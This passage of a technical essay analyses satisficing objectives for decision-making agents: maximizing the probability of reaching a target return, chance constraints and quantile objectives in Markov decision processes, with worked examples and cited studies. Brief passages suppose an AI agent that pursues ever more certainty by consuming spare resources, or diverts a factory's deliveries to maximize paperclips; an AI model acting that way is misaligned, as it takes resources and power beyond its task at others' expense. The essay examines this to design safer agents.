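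Jobst Heitzig, who works on the SatisfIA project, replied to Turner's broader claim that no scheme based on expected utility escapes the tendency. He had not found a formal proof and suspected that the argument relies on an unstated assumption that policies are chosen uniformly at random, which SatisfIA does not propose. The 2022 paper does contain a proof, which does not require a uniform choice among all acceptable policies. But Heitzig's suspicion is nearly right, because a procedure that depends only on expected utilities must give any two options with the same expected utility the same probability. The theorem does not cover rules that distinguish between such options by some further property.

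Heitzig wants to select among acceptable policies using explicit safety criteria, such as how much power or how many resources the agent has at each step. When two policies have the same expected return, these criteria can be used to select the one that gives the agent less power. He sees computation as the main difficulty, because even counting the states an agent can reach may take too long in a large environment, and he hopes that approximations will be good enough. If they are, the safety criteria will restrain the agent, and the threshold will leave a range of policies to select from.

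## Maximizing the probability of reaching a target

A target $g$ applies to the return that the agent actually receives, not to the expected return. The agent chooses a policy that makes it as likely as possible to reach the target:

$$\max_\pi P_\pi(G\ge g).$$

In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Xu and Mannor give the example of someone driving to the airport who cares more about catching the plane than about the expected travel time.

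In the game show, a contestant with a target of 10 has to pass after a win and succeeds half the time. With a target of 9, either prize is enough, so Sally can take the 9 without breaking any earlier plan. With a target above 10, every policy has a success probability of 0, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

Operations researchers connected this objective with satisficing in the 1960s. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), Charnes and Cooper compared maximizing expected value, minimizing variance and maximizing the probability of reaching a given level as aims for planning under uncertainty. They called the last the P-model and interpreted it as a way to study Simon's satisficing. In *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1965), Charnes and Kirby described the level as one that a person or firm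 regards as satisfactory whenever they achieve it. The person or firm gains nothing by exceeding the level, so many different plans may be equally good. They may also prefer a gamble with a lower expected value if it is more likely to reach the level.

### Why the state is not enough

A policy for this objective generally has to account for the reward the agent has already received. Xu and Mannor show this with a two-step process and a target of 0. The first step gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between action $a$, which gives 0 for certain, and action $b$, which gives +1 or −2 with equal probability.

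The agent is in the same state before the second step whether it has gained or lost, so a policy that sees only the state has to treat the two cases alike. If it always takes $a$, it succeeds when the first step brought +1, which is half the time. If it always takes $b$, it succeeds when $b$ brings +1, which is also half the time. Choosing between $a$ and $b$ at random does not help either. But an agent that remembers the first result can take $a$ after a gain, which secures success, and $b$ after a loss, which succeeds half the time. Its overall probability of success is

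$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.75.$$

An agent that replans with the full target makes the same mistake as one without a memory. Before the second step, it chooses the action most likely to bring at least 0 from then on, which is always $a$. After a loss, $a$ leaves its total at −1, so it is certain to fail. Its overall probability of success drops from 0.75 to 0.5, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

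Lowering the target by the reward already received corrects this mistake. That adjustment was not enough when the target was an expected return. But whether the agent reaches a target return depends only on the outcome that actually occurs, so the state and the return still needed contain everything relevant.

### The dynamic program

Let $W(s,x)$ be the highest achievable probability of obtaining a return of at least $x$ from state $s$ onward. The pair $(s,x)$ is the augmented state, and $x$ is the return still needed to reach the target. If $x$ is negative, the agent can lose up to $|x|$ and still reach the target.

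1. At every terminal state, set $W(s,x)=1$ if $x\le 0$ and $W(s,x)=0$ if $x>0$.
2. Work backwards from the terminal states. For each pair $(s,x)$ and each action, average the values of the pairs that may follow, and keep the highest average:

$$W(s,x)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,W\bigl(s',\,x-r(s,a,s')\bigr).$$

3. Record an action that achieves this maximum as the policy's choice at $(s,x)$.
4. To act, start from $(s_0,g)$, take the recorded action, subtract the number received from $x$, and look up the next pair.

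In Xu and Mannor's example, the agent needs −1 after a gain and +1 after a loss. When it needs −1, action $a$ always succeeds and $b$ succeeds half the time, so $W=1$. When it needs +1, $a$ always fails and $b$ succeeds half the time, so $W=0.5$. The average of these two values is 0.75.

The recursion has no intermediate rewards, only a final 1 or 0. If no later reward in the original problem can be negative, the agent can stop as soon as $x$ reaches 0. Otherwise its return may still fall below the target, and it has to guard against this until the end. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) uses the same construction to minimize the probability that the return ends at or below a given level, replacing the maximum with a minimum.

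Xu and Mannor prove that no further information about the past improves the result. Randomizing does not improve it either. Following a randomized policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random, so its success probability is an average of the deterministic policies' success probabilities, and the best of those policies does at least as well as the average.

The drawback is that there can be many augmented states. If all rewards are integers between $-K$ and $K$ and the episode lasts $T$ steps, the accumulated return has at most $2TK+1$ possible values, so the table stays manageable when $K$ is small. Xia and Pan note that with arbitrary rewards, the number of possible accumulated returns can grow exponentially with $T$.

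Xu and Mannor show that the problem is NP-hard by reducing the knapsack problem to it. For each item, the agent either declines and gets nothing or accepts and gets the item's value $v_i$. Accepting an item of weight $w_i$ also risks a loss too large to make up, which the agent avoids with probability $2^{-w_i}$. If the accepted items have total weight $w$, the agent avoids such a loss on all of them with probability $2^{-w}$. It can therefore reach a total value of $V$ with probability at least $2^{-W}$ exactly when some collection of items worth at least $V$ weighs no more than $W$.

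One method for arbitrary rewards rounds the numbers to a grid. The resulting policy is at least as likely to reach the target $V$ as any policy is to reach the slightly higher target $V+\varepsilon$. The computation takes longer as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### A maximizer with a two-valued utility

Suppose a return has a utility $u$ of 1 if it is at least $g$ and 0 if it is lower. The expected utility of a policy is then

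$$E_\pi[u(G)]=1\cdot P_\pi(G\ge g)+0\cdot P_\pi(G<g)=P_\pi(G\ge g).$$

Maximizing the probability of reaching a target is a case of maximizing expected utility, where utility is 1 if the agent reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. Simon's payoff function uses the same two values, but an agent that maximizes their average has to compare all its options, and it takes the best one even if that option will almost certainly fail.

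The same method works when success means reaching a target state instead of accumulating a return. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, consider a process that should enter a set of target states before it enters a set of forbidden ones. For example, an investor may want to reach a certain level of wealth without first falling below a minimum. They compute the highest probability of success by maximizing the expected total reward until the process enters either set.

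Because the objective is an expected utility, it passes the replanning test. Let $h$ stand for everything that has happened up to some point in the episode. The probability of success at the start is an average over the possible histories:

$$P_\pi(G\ge g)=\sum_h P_\pi(h)\,P_\pi(G\ge g\mid h).$$

An agent that replans after $h$ maximizes one of the terms on the right and leaves the others unchanged. If it could increase that term, making the same change in the original plan would have increased the whole sum, so the original plan would not have been optimal. Replanning may therefore switch the agent to an equally good continuation, but it cannot reduce the probability of success. This holds as long as the agent remembers how much it still needs.

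The agent is consistent because it is a maximizer. Like the agent that keeps recounting its nine paperclips, it always gains something from more certainty. Suppose it has a 0.99 chance of success and can take any number of precautions, each of which removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The first precaution raises the chance by 0.009, to 0.999, and the second raises it by 0.0009, to 0.9999. The gains keep shrinking, but the objective gives no weight to the resources that precautions use, so the agent continues until it runs out of resources.

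The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-term risks of AI, illustrates the problem with the enchanted broom of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. The broom only has to fill one cauldron, but it will use any spare resources to become more certain that the cauldron is full.

A designer could subtract a penalty from the agent's objective for each precaution it takes. If the penalty equaled a 0.001 loss in the probability of success, the agent in the example would take the precaution that gains 0.009 and decline the one that gains only 0.0009, stopping at 0.999. But it would then be maximizing the probability of success minus the penalties, and it would still ignore any side effect that had no penalty.

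### Requiring a probability of at least $p$

A more direct way to stop the agent from pursuing certainty is to accept every policy whose probability of success is high enough:

$$P_\pi(G\ge g)\ge p.$$

With $p=0.99$, the agent in the example needs no precautions. This definition is satisficing in the full sense, and it corresponds to the rule in Simon's 1953 draft that limits the probability of falling below a level.

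Requiring a success probability of at least $p$ also sets a threshold on an expectation, since the probability of success is the expected value of a utility that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It therefore fails under replanning, as other such thresholds do. Suppose an agent with $p=0.5$ faces a fair coin toss. If it loses, it fails. If it wins, it can choose between a course of action that succeeds with probability 0.8 and one that always succeeds. At the start, only a plan to choose certain success after a win is acceptable, because $0.5\times1=0.5$. But after a win, the 0.8 option also meets the threshold. If the agent reapplies the threshold then and chooses that option, its overall probability of success is only $0.5\times0.8=0.4$.

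An agent that tracks only the return it still needs can still fail in this way, because it does not track how reliably it must reach the target. It must also carry forward a required probability of reaching the target from each possible next state, just as an agent with a threshold on its expected return carries forward thresholds. In the example, the requirement after a loss can only be 0, so the requirement after a win must be 1. With $p=0.4$, the agent needs only 0.8 after a win and may choose either course. With $p=0.45$, it needs 0.9, which it can achieve by choosing certain success or by tossing another coin to decide between the two courses.

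Charnes and Kirby had distinguished the two readings of such a requirement in 1965. The planner computes the probability from the joint distribution of everything that may happen if the chance constraint is total, and recomputes it at each stage, given what has happened so far, if the constraint is conditional. The agent in the coin example adopts a total constraint at the start and mistakes it for a conditional one after the toss.

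As with thresholds on the expected return, neither the total nor the conditional constraint suits every purpose. Suppose $p=0.9$ and a first attempt at a task has a 0.9 chance of success. Under a total constraint, the agent may give up after a failed attempt even if a second would be certain to work, because the first attempt alone gives the required chance of success. A conditional constraint rules this out by requiring a 0.9 chance of success after the failure too. But Charnes and Kirby consider it quite likely that a conditional constraint will be impossible to satisfy after some events, as it is when the agent loses the coin toss. They let the required probability depend on earlier observations.

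The requirement also needs a rule for choosing among the policies that meet it. Xu and Mannor study the version in which the agent still maximizes its expected return, but only among policies that reach the target with probability at least $p$. They give each augmented state two final rewards, the accumulated return and a 1 or 0 for success, and solve the result as an ordinary constrained MDP. This agent may have to randomize to meet the requirement exactly, unlike one that only maximizes its chance of success.

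### Gambling when behind

The two-valued utility assigns the same value to a near miss and a disaster, so how much risk the agent takes depends on how far it is from the target.

Suppose that the agent can choose between two actions at each step. The safe action brings 1. The risky action brings 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The dynamic program gives these probabilities of success, with the best next action in each case:

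| Return still needed | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (safe) | 1 (either) |
| 2 | 0.1 (risky) | 1 (safe) |
| 4 | 0.1 (risky) | 0.19 (risky) |
| 5 | 0 (either) | 0.1 (either) |
| 8 | 0 (either) | 0.01 (risky) |

An agent that needs 2 and has two steps left takes the safe action twice and is certain to succeed. If it needs 4, two safe actions are not enough, so it takes the risky action and, if this fails, takes it again. Its chance of success is $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$. If it took the safe action first, it would still need 3 from the last step and would have only one chance of 0.1.

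Two risky actions have an expected return of 0.8, whereas two safe ones have an expected return of 2, so an agent that maximizes expected return would always play safe. An agent with a target plays safe or gambles depending on how much more it needs, even though the actions and their probabilities are the same. An agent that is 2 short of its target plays safe, but it would gamble if someone took 2 away from it.

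An agent can also gamble because it doesn't subtract earlier returns from its target. Suppose an agent with a target of 2 plays safe in the first step and receives 1. If it replans with the full target, it tries to get 2 from the one remaining step, which only the risky action can provide. It gambles and succeeds with probability 0.1, although another safe step would have reached the target.

Worse, the size of a possible loss makes no difference to an agent that would otherwise fail. With one step left and a return of 4 still needed, it takes the risky action even if the bad outcome is −1,000,000 instead of 0. Adding forbidden states, as Chatterjee and colleagues do, does not change this if entering them only counts as failure. A designer could give ruinous outcomes a utility of $-M$, below the 0 for an ordinary failure. The gamble would then be worth $0.1-0.9M$, so the agent would play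 safe if $M$ were greater than 1/9. It would remain time-consistent, because it would still maximize the expected value of a fixed utility, but the designer would have to specify in advance which outcomes are ruinous.

If the target is out of reach, every action has a success probability of 0, and the agent's behavior depends entirely on its selection rule. In the table, this happens when the agent needs 5 with one step left. Under this objective, missing the target narrowly is no better than missing it by a lot.

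*Situationally Aware Options* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2017) reports both caution and risk-taking in a simulated soccer game. A striker faced a goalkeeper for up to 150 time steps and learned to maximize the probability that its total reward would reach 1. The rewards included a continuing bonus while its team was winning and a continuing penalty otherwise. When its team was one goal behind, the striker learned to kick the ball hard and shoot. It scored 74.3 goals and lost the ball to the goalkeeper 21 times per 100 episodes. When its team was one goal ahead, the striker dribbled slowly and then stood on the ball once it had reached its target. It scored only 1.3 goals and lost the ball 7.3 times per 100 episodes.

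A striker trained to maximize its expected reward from one goal behind scored only 1.7 goals per 100 episodes. It had settled for collecting small rewards for dribbling and moving toward the ball. Mankowitz and colleagues describe this as a poor local optimum of hand-designed rewards, so the comparison does not show that a target generally leads to more goals. But a target can keep a learning agent from getting stuck in such an optimum, as it did here, because the small rewards were not enough to reach the target.

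### Learning a reliable policy

The soccer player learned its policy from experience without solving the dynamic program exactly. In *R2L*, Farhi (2025) presents a general form of this approach, called reliable reinforcement learning. The learner observes the state and the return still needed, and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary problem of maximizing expected reward, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning can solve it.

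Farhi tests the method on a routing problem in which a traveler has to reach a destination within a time budget. The augmented state is the traveler's location and the time left. The chosen road determines the next location, so only the travel time is random. Each road's travel time has a mean between 1 and 5 units and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5.

The smaller experiments use a five-by-five grid of locations. For a trip between opposite corners, the learned probability of arriving on time stays below 0.5 with a budget of 20 or less and is close to 1 with a budget of 23 or more. From a location one step diagonally inward from the starting corner, the corresponding budgets are 14 and 18. The probabilities settle after about 40 to 60 million training episodes, which is a large number for a network of 25 locations.

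The best route also changes with the time left. From the center of the grid, the policy sends the traveler down with less than about 17 units left and right with more. Farhi explains this as a switch from a shorter but potentially riskier route to a longer and more reliable one, which would be a mild form of gambling when behind. But a traveler who starts farther away is almost certain to arrive with 18 units, so the two routes may offer nearly the same chance of arriving on time when the policy switches.

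For larger networks, Farhi uses a neural network to estimate the success probabilities. Training on a single workstation took about 44 minutes (28.8 million steps) for a grid of 10 by 10 locations and 16.5 hours (800.5 million steps) for one of 60 by 60, so the method remains practical on networks where a complete table would be very large. Farhi does not report how much more often the learned routes arrive on time than those with the shortest expected travel time.

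Farhi departs from the stated objective by multiplying the value of later success by a discount factor of 0.99 at every step, so the learned values are not exact probabilities. The shortest path between opposite corners of the small grid has eight roads, so certain arrival would count as only $0.99^8\approx0.92$. The agent may therefore prefer a route with fewer roads to a slightly more reliable one. A discount factor of 1 would remove this bias, and the time budget would still limit the length of the trip.

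Farhi calls the tradeoff between the target and the probability of reaching it the "price of reliability". In one example, raising the time budget from 80 to 90 increases the probability of arriving on time from 0.36 to 0.84. Farhi attributes these figures to the corner-to-corner trip on the small grid, but they cannot be right for that trip, because a budget of 23 is almost always enough. Even so, a less demanding target is never harder to reach. One can also fix the probability and find the most demanding target the agent can reach with that probability, which turns the problem into one about quantiles.

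## Optimizing a quantile of the return

With a quantile objective, the designer fixes a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 instead of a target, and the agent makes the $\tau$-quantile of its return as high as possible. Under a policy $\pi$, this quantile is

$$q_\tau(\pi)=\min\{x : P_\pi(G\le x)\ge\tau\}.$$

*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) gives the example of a physician who treats a risk-averse patient and looks for the drug regime with the highest 0.1-quantile of health improvement, which is the improvement the patient has at least a 90 percent chance of reaching. Banks call the same quantity value at risk and use it to decide how much capital they need. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) points out that a quantile requires only a ranking of outcomes, so the designer does not have to specify how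 much better one outcome is than another.

In the game show, half of all contestants lose the toss and get 8, so for any $\tau$ up to 0.5, the quantile is 8 whether a contestant takes or passes after a win. For a higher $\tau$, the quantile is 10 for a contestant who always passes and 9 for one who always takes. At $\tau=0.75$, a contestant who passes with probability $p$ after a win gets 9 or less with probability $1-p/2$, so the quantile is 10 if $p$ is above 0.5 and 9 otherwise. Passing after 60% of wins therefore gives the same quantile as always passing.

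### Maximizing a quantile or requiring one

An agent that makes a quantile as large as possible is still a maximizer. When a plan's outcome is certain, all its quantiles equal that outcome. If the yields in the errand program's table were certain, the program would divert the factory's deliveries at every $\tau$, because a million paperclips is the highest outcome. A low $\tau$ makes an agent careful about bad luck but does not limit how much it tries to get.

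The quantile becomes a satisficing standard only when the agent accepts every policy whose quantile is at least some level $g$. With finitely many possible returns, this is a limit on the chance of falling short:

$$q_\tau(\pi)\ge g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P_\pi(G<g)<\tau.$$

Apart from the strict inequality, this is the earlier requirement to reach a target with a probability of at least $1-\tau$, and it fails under replanning in the same way. A contestant who requires a 0.75-quantile of at least 10 has to pass with a probability above 0.5 after a win. But if the contestant applies the requirement again at that point, any probability above 0.25 is enough.

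Like a target, a quantile does not reflect the size of a shortfall. A plan that returns 50 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses a million has the same 0.1-quantile as one that always returns 50.

### From quantiles to probabilities

One can find the highest quantile by solving a series of target problems. Xia and Pan arrange them in two levels. The inner problem fixes a return $x$ and looks for the policy with the lowest probability of ending at or below it:

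$$F^*(x)=\min_\pi P_\pi(G\le x).$$

This is the dynamic program that tracks the return still needed. The outer problem adjusts $x$. If $F^*(x)<\tau$, some policy has a $\tau$-quantile above $x$, so $x$ is too low. If $F^*(x)\ge\tau$, no policy has a $\tau$-quantile above $x$. The highest achievable quantile is therefore the smallest $x$ for which $F^*(x)\ge\tau$.

The game show has three possible returns. At $\tau=0.75$, the calculation goes as follows:

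- For $x=8$, every policy has a probability of 0.5 of ending at or below 8. This is less than 0.75, so the contestant can do better than 8.
- For $x=9$, a contestant who always passes has a probability of 0.5 of ending at or below 9, so the contestant can do better than 9.
- For $x=10$, the probability is 1 under every policy, so 10 is the highest achievable quantile.

The last step finds the optimal value but not the optimal policy, because all policies are tied at $x=10$. Xia and Pan show that the agent should use the policy that solves the inner problem for the return just below the optimum. In this example, that return is 9 and the policy is to pass.

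Trying every possible return takes too long when there are many. Gilbert and colleagues had already used a binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range and discards one half each time. If returns range from 0 to 100 and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, ten inner problems are enough. Xia and Pan instead use policy iteration. They compute the quantile of an initial policy, solve the inner problem for that value, and switch to the new policy if its probability of a return at or below that value is less than $\tau$. A contestant who starts by always taking has a quantile of 9, finds that passing lowers the probability of ending at or below 9 to 0.5, and switches. The new policy has a quantile of 10, which cannot be improved, so the procedure stops.

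Their largest experiments concern a related objective, the quantile of the reward in a single step after the process has settled into its long-run pattern. With 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, policy iteration took 1,349 seconds. Xia and Pan estimate that solving the inner problem for all 951,511 possible rewards would have taken 103 days. This is a weak baseline, because a binary search over the same rewards would solve only about 20 inner problems and take about three minutes, at the estimated nine seconds each.

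They also apply the method to a small power grid that stores renewable energy and trades with the main grid. The best achievable quantile of the power sold is −1.6 at $\tau=0.1$, −0.6 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.6 at $\tau=0.9$, where negative numbers mean buying. Xia and Pan set $\tau$ to 0.9 to make the small grid less dependent on the main one, but a 0.9-quantile of 0.6 guarantees sales of 0.6 or more only slightly over a tenth of the time. When higher values are better, a high $\tau$ is an optimistic standard, and a low one would be better for avoiding shortages.

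### Dividing the level among the next states

Li and colleagues work with the quantile directly. Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the highest $\tau$-quantile that the agent can achieve from state $s$ onward. When the agent takes an action, it assigns a level $\ell(s')$ to every possible next state, and the average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed $\tau$:

$$v(s,\tau)=\max_a\,\max_{\ell}\,\min_{s':\,\ell(s')<1}\bigl[r(s,a,s')+v(s',\ell(s'))\bigr],\qquad \sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\ell(s')\le\tau.$$

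One can think of $\tau$ as an allowance for bad outcomes. The level of a next state is the share of outcomes there that the agent may ignore. If the level is 1, the agent ignores the whole state, so the minimum excludes it. The lowest value among the remaining states determines the result.

This suggests a simple way to divide the allowance for a given action:

1. Give every next state a level of 0.
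2. Find the state with the lowest value and raise its level until its value increases, or until the level reaches 1 and the state drops out.
3. Repeat until the weighted average of the levels reaches $\tau$.

The agent does this for every action and keeps the best one, working backwards from the terminal states. When it acts and reaches the next state, it uses the level it assigned to that state. The augmented state is the state of the world and the current level.

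In the game show at $\tau=0.75$, the state after a loss has the lowest value, 8, and a higher level does not improve it. The contestant therefore assigns it a level of 1, which uses $0.5\times1=0.5$ of the allowance. The remaining 0.25 allows a level of 0.5 after a win, because a win has a probability of 0.5. At that level, passing gives 10 and taking gives 9, so the contestant passes. This level also gives the correct condition for a quantile of at least 10. The chance of getting less than 10 after a win must stay below 0.5, so the contestant must pass with a probability above 0.5, as at the start.

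The recursion needs a small correction. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the weighted average must be strictly less than $\tau$ for the quantile as defined here. The correction matters only at exact ties. Suppose a fair coin decides between returns of 0 and 10, and $\tau=0.5$. The return is 0 or less with probability 0.5, so the quantile is 0. But under the original condition the agent could ignore the bad outcome, because doing so brings the weighted average to exactly 0.5, and the recursion would give 10. That is the upper quantile, a variant that takes the highest value consistent with $\tau$ instead of the lowest. In the game show, the level after a win must now be slightly below 0.5, and the contestant still passes.

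The objective does not constrain what the agent does in a state it has written off. Li and colleagues define the quantile at level 1 as the highest possible return, so an agent that follows their rule exactly pursues the best possible outcome there, however unlikely. Suppose a contestant who loses the toss may exchange the 8 for a lottery ticket that wins 12 once in a million times and is otherwise worthless. At level 1, the contestant takes the ticket. An agent that cannot reach its target gambles in the same way, but this agent had already planned for the gamble at the start.

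A designer who cares about the size of bad outcomes may prefer the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction of cases. Several researchers had proposed a recursion for CVaR that also assigns levels to the next states. Hau and colleagues prove that this recursion can give the wrong answer. In their counterexample, a fair coin decides whether the agent gets 10 or has to choose between 0 and a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The average over the worst half of cases is 0 if the agent takes the 0 and −14 if it gambles, but the recursion gives 4.

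The mistake in the recursion for the CVaR is the order of choices. With a quantile, the agent chooses both its actions and the levels to make the result as high as possible, so the order makes no difference. With the CVaR, the levels are those that make the result as low as possible, as if an opponent had set them. The recursion lets the agent choose a different policy for each setting of the levels, but a real agent has to choose one policy for all of them. Methods that keep track of the accumulated return do not have this problem.

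### A preference reversal

An agent that replans with its original $\tau$ may abandon a good plan. Suppose $\tau=0.6$ and an episode starts with a fair coin toss. If the agent loses, its return is 0. If it wins, it can choose a certain return of 5 or a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

At the start, if the agent plans to take the 5, it ends up with nothing with probability 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so the quantile is 5. If it plans to gamble, it ends up with nothing with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.4=0.7$, which is more than 0.6, so the quantile is 0. The agent therefore plans to take the 5.

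After a win, the gamble fails with probability 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so its quantile is now 10, while the quantile of the certain 5 is still 5. An agent that replans with $\tau=0.6$ therefore gambles, although nothing unforeseen has happened. This lowers the quantile of its return, as seen from the start, from 5 to 0.

The recursion prevents this. Disregarding the loss uses up 0.5 of the allowance and leaves 0.1, which becomes a quantile level of 0.2 after a win. The gamble fails with probability 0.4, so its 0.2-quantile is 0 and the agent chooses the certain 5.

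How often the two calculations disagree depends on $\tau$:

| Level $\tau$ | Highest quantile at the start | Best plan at the start | Choice after a win with the same $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | 0 | Either | Certain 5 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 0 | Either | Gamble |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 5 | Certain 5 | Gamble |
| Above 0.7 | 10 | Gamble | Gamble |

Replanning can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose that winning the toss brings 20, losing it leads to the choice between the certain 5 and the gamble, and $\tau=0.3$. At the start, a plan to gamble fails with probability 0.2, so its quantile is 10, while a plan to take the 5 has a quantile of 5. If the agent loses the toss and replans with $\tau=0.3$, the gamble fails with probability 0.4 and its quantile is 0, so the agent takes the 5. The recursion would have raised the level to 0.6 and kept the gamble. Li and colleagues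 find that the level generally tends to fall after good results, which makes the agent more conservative, and to rise after bad ones.

*Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) studies investors who want to maximize the median of their final wealth, which is the case $\tau=0.5$. If an investor keeps replanning to maximize the median, the multiple of their wealth that they put at risk grows without limit as the end approaches. An investor who sticks to the initial plan gets the highest median as seen from the start. A third kind of investor knows they cannot commit to a plan, so they choose a strategy that they will have no reason to abandon later, although that median is lower than it would be with commitment.

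Gilbert and colleagues list similar responses. The agent may replan at every step, keep to its initial policy, or choose a policy that compromises between its quantiles at different times. They have the agent keep to its initial policy, because replanning may lead to a worse sequence of choices than another available one.

### In what sense the objective is consistent

Li and colleagues accept that a quantile with a fixed $\tau$ is not time-consistent in the usual sense. Time consistency requires that if one policy is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is also at least as good beforehand. The 0.6-quantile violates this rule for the gamble, which is better after a win (10 against 5) and equal after a loss, but worse at the start.

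They prove that the rule does hold if the first policy's quantile is at least as high at every level between 0 and 1, not just at a single level. The gamble does not meet this condition because, after a win, its quantile at level 0.2 is 0, while the other policy's is 5. They therefore argue that one can also regard the quantile as a time-consistent measure if the level may change along the way.

The theorem's condition is strict because it requires one policy to have higher quantiles at every level. Such a policy is at least as likely to reach any target and has at least as high an expected return, so an agent with almost any sensible objective would prefer it. Most real choices involve accepting a lower quantile at one level to get a higher one at another, and the theorem does not rule out a reversal in these cases. An agent passes the replanning test only if it carries forward the levels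 from the recursion. Its choice may then depend on a loss that did not happen, as with thresholds on the expected return.

The agent can also remember the quantile it expected to achieve at the start, which is 5 in the example. If it then maximizes its probability of reaching 5, it takes the certain 5 after a win. Its target is now fixed, so it can replan safely as long as it does not work out a new target halfway through. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage et al., 2024) shows how to translate this memory into a level. The agent subtracts the reward it has just received from the quantile it was aiming for. Its new level is the lowest one at which it can still get the rest from the new state. After a win in the example, the agent still needs 5 and can get it for certain, so the level is 0. After a loss it cannot get 5, and the level is 1.

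### When to start HIV treatment

Li and colleagues apply their method to women with HIV in the United States, aged 20 to 90. Every six months, a patient either waits or starts antiretroviral therapy, which she then continues for life. The treatment protects the immune system but increases the risk of heart disease. The state consists of her age, her time on treatment and her CD4 count, a measure of immune strength. The return is the number of quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

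Li and colleagues compute policies for $\tau=0.2$, 0.5 and 0.8. At all three levels, older patients and those with high CD4 counts tend to wait. Patients with a higher $\tau$ tend to start treatment sooner. For example, a cautious 60-year-old with a CD4 count of 200 waits, while a less cautious one with the same count starts treatment. They explain that the less cautious patient is more willing to accept the risk to her heart for the benefit to her immune system.

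They also simulated 50,000 life courses of a 20-year-old with a CD4 count of 300 to 350 who follows the policy with the highest expected return. They compared each quantile of her results with the best achievable value for that quantile and found more room for improvement at the higher quantiles. This suggests that this policy already serves cautious patients fairly well and that a quantile objective would mainly help those willing to take risks.

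The results depend on a simulation model, and Li and colleagues report that the computed policies are unstable near the points where the advice changes from waiting to starting. A woman who adopts $\tau=0.2$ at age 20 may have a different level at 60, so the advice for a 60-year-old at $\tau=0.2$ applies to someone whose level is 0.2 at that age. None of these patients is a satisficer, since each wants as many life years as possible at her level. A satisficing patient would name a number of years she considers enough and accept any treatment plan that keeps the risk of falling short below $\tau$.

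Finding the policies is reasonably fast if the rewards are whole numbers. With $A$ actions, $S$ states, $H$ steps and rewards of at most $R$, the computing time grows no faster than $ASH\cdot\max(RH,S)$, and a single pass gives the best quantiles for all levels. If the rewards are not whole numbers, one may have to round them, as with a target. Xia and Pan compared their policy iteration with this algorithm on random problems. They started from 50 steps, 10 states and 10 actions, and changed one of these numbers or the maximum reward at a time. The two methods took similar times on average, but the times for policy iteration varied much less from problem to problem. When the number of steps was changed, their standard deviation was 1.2, compared with 59.7 for the other algorithm.

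### Learning with unknown probabilities

These methods require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. Hau and colleagues remove this requirement by drawing the level for the next state uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The return's quantile at a level drawn this way has the same distribution as the return, so the agent can estimate the quantile it needs from experience. They prove that the resulting form of Q-learning converges, but do not establish how long it takes.

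Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, give a limit on the cost of learning. Their algorithm, UCB–QRL, estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes and considers all models that are plausible given the data. It then follows the policy that achieves the highest quantile in any of these models. This optimism leads the agent to explore, since it tries policies that might turn out to be good. The regret is the difference between the best achievable quantile and the quantile of the policy that the agent used, added up over all episodes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the regret is with high probability at most of the order

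$$\left(\frac{2}{\kappa}\right)^{H}H\sqrt{SAHN},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the probability of each value that the remaining return can take. If it is small, a slight error in the estimated probabilities can shift the quantile a long way.

The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode eventually approaches zero. But it also grows exponentially with the length of an episode, while comparable bounds for the expected return are of the order $H\sqrt{SAN}$. With $\kappa=0.5$ and ten steps, the extra factor $(2/\kappa)^H$ is about a million. Regret can never exceed $H$ per episode, and the bound improves on this limit only after about $(2/\kappa)^{2H}SAH$ episodes, which is more than a trillion in this case. $\kappa$ can also be much smaller than 0.5. For example, if the return is the number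 of heads in ten fair coin tosses, its highest value has a probability of only 1/1024. The algorithm may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave an efficient method for the optimistic planning step to future work. They conjecture that without a known $\kappa$, the average regret of their algorithm may never approach zero in some problems.

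More recent work suggests that the exponential factor is not inherent in the objective. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) replaces the quantile with a smoothed version. The main learning term in its bound grows as $H^2\sqrt{SAN}$, although the bound also includes a term for the accumulated effect of the smoothing. The paper also proves that for every learning algorithm, there are problems in which the expected regret is at least on the order of $H\sqrt{AN}$ times a factor that depends on $\tau$.

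## Sampling from the best fraction of a base distribution

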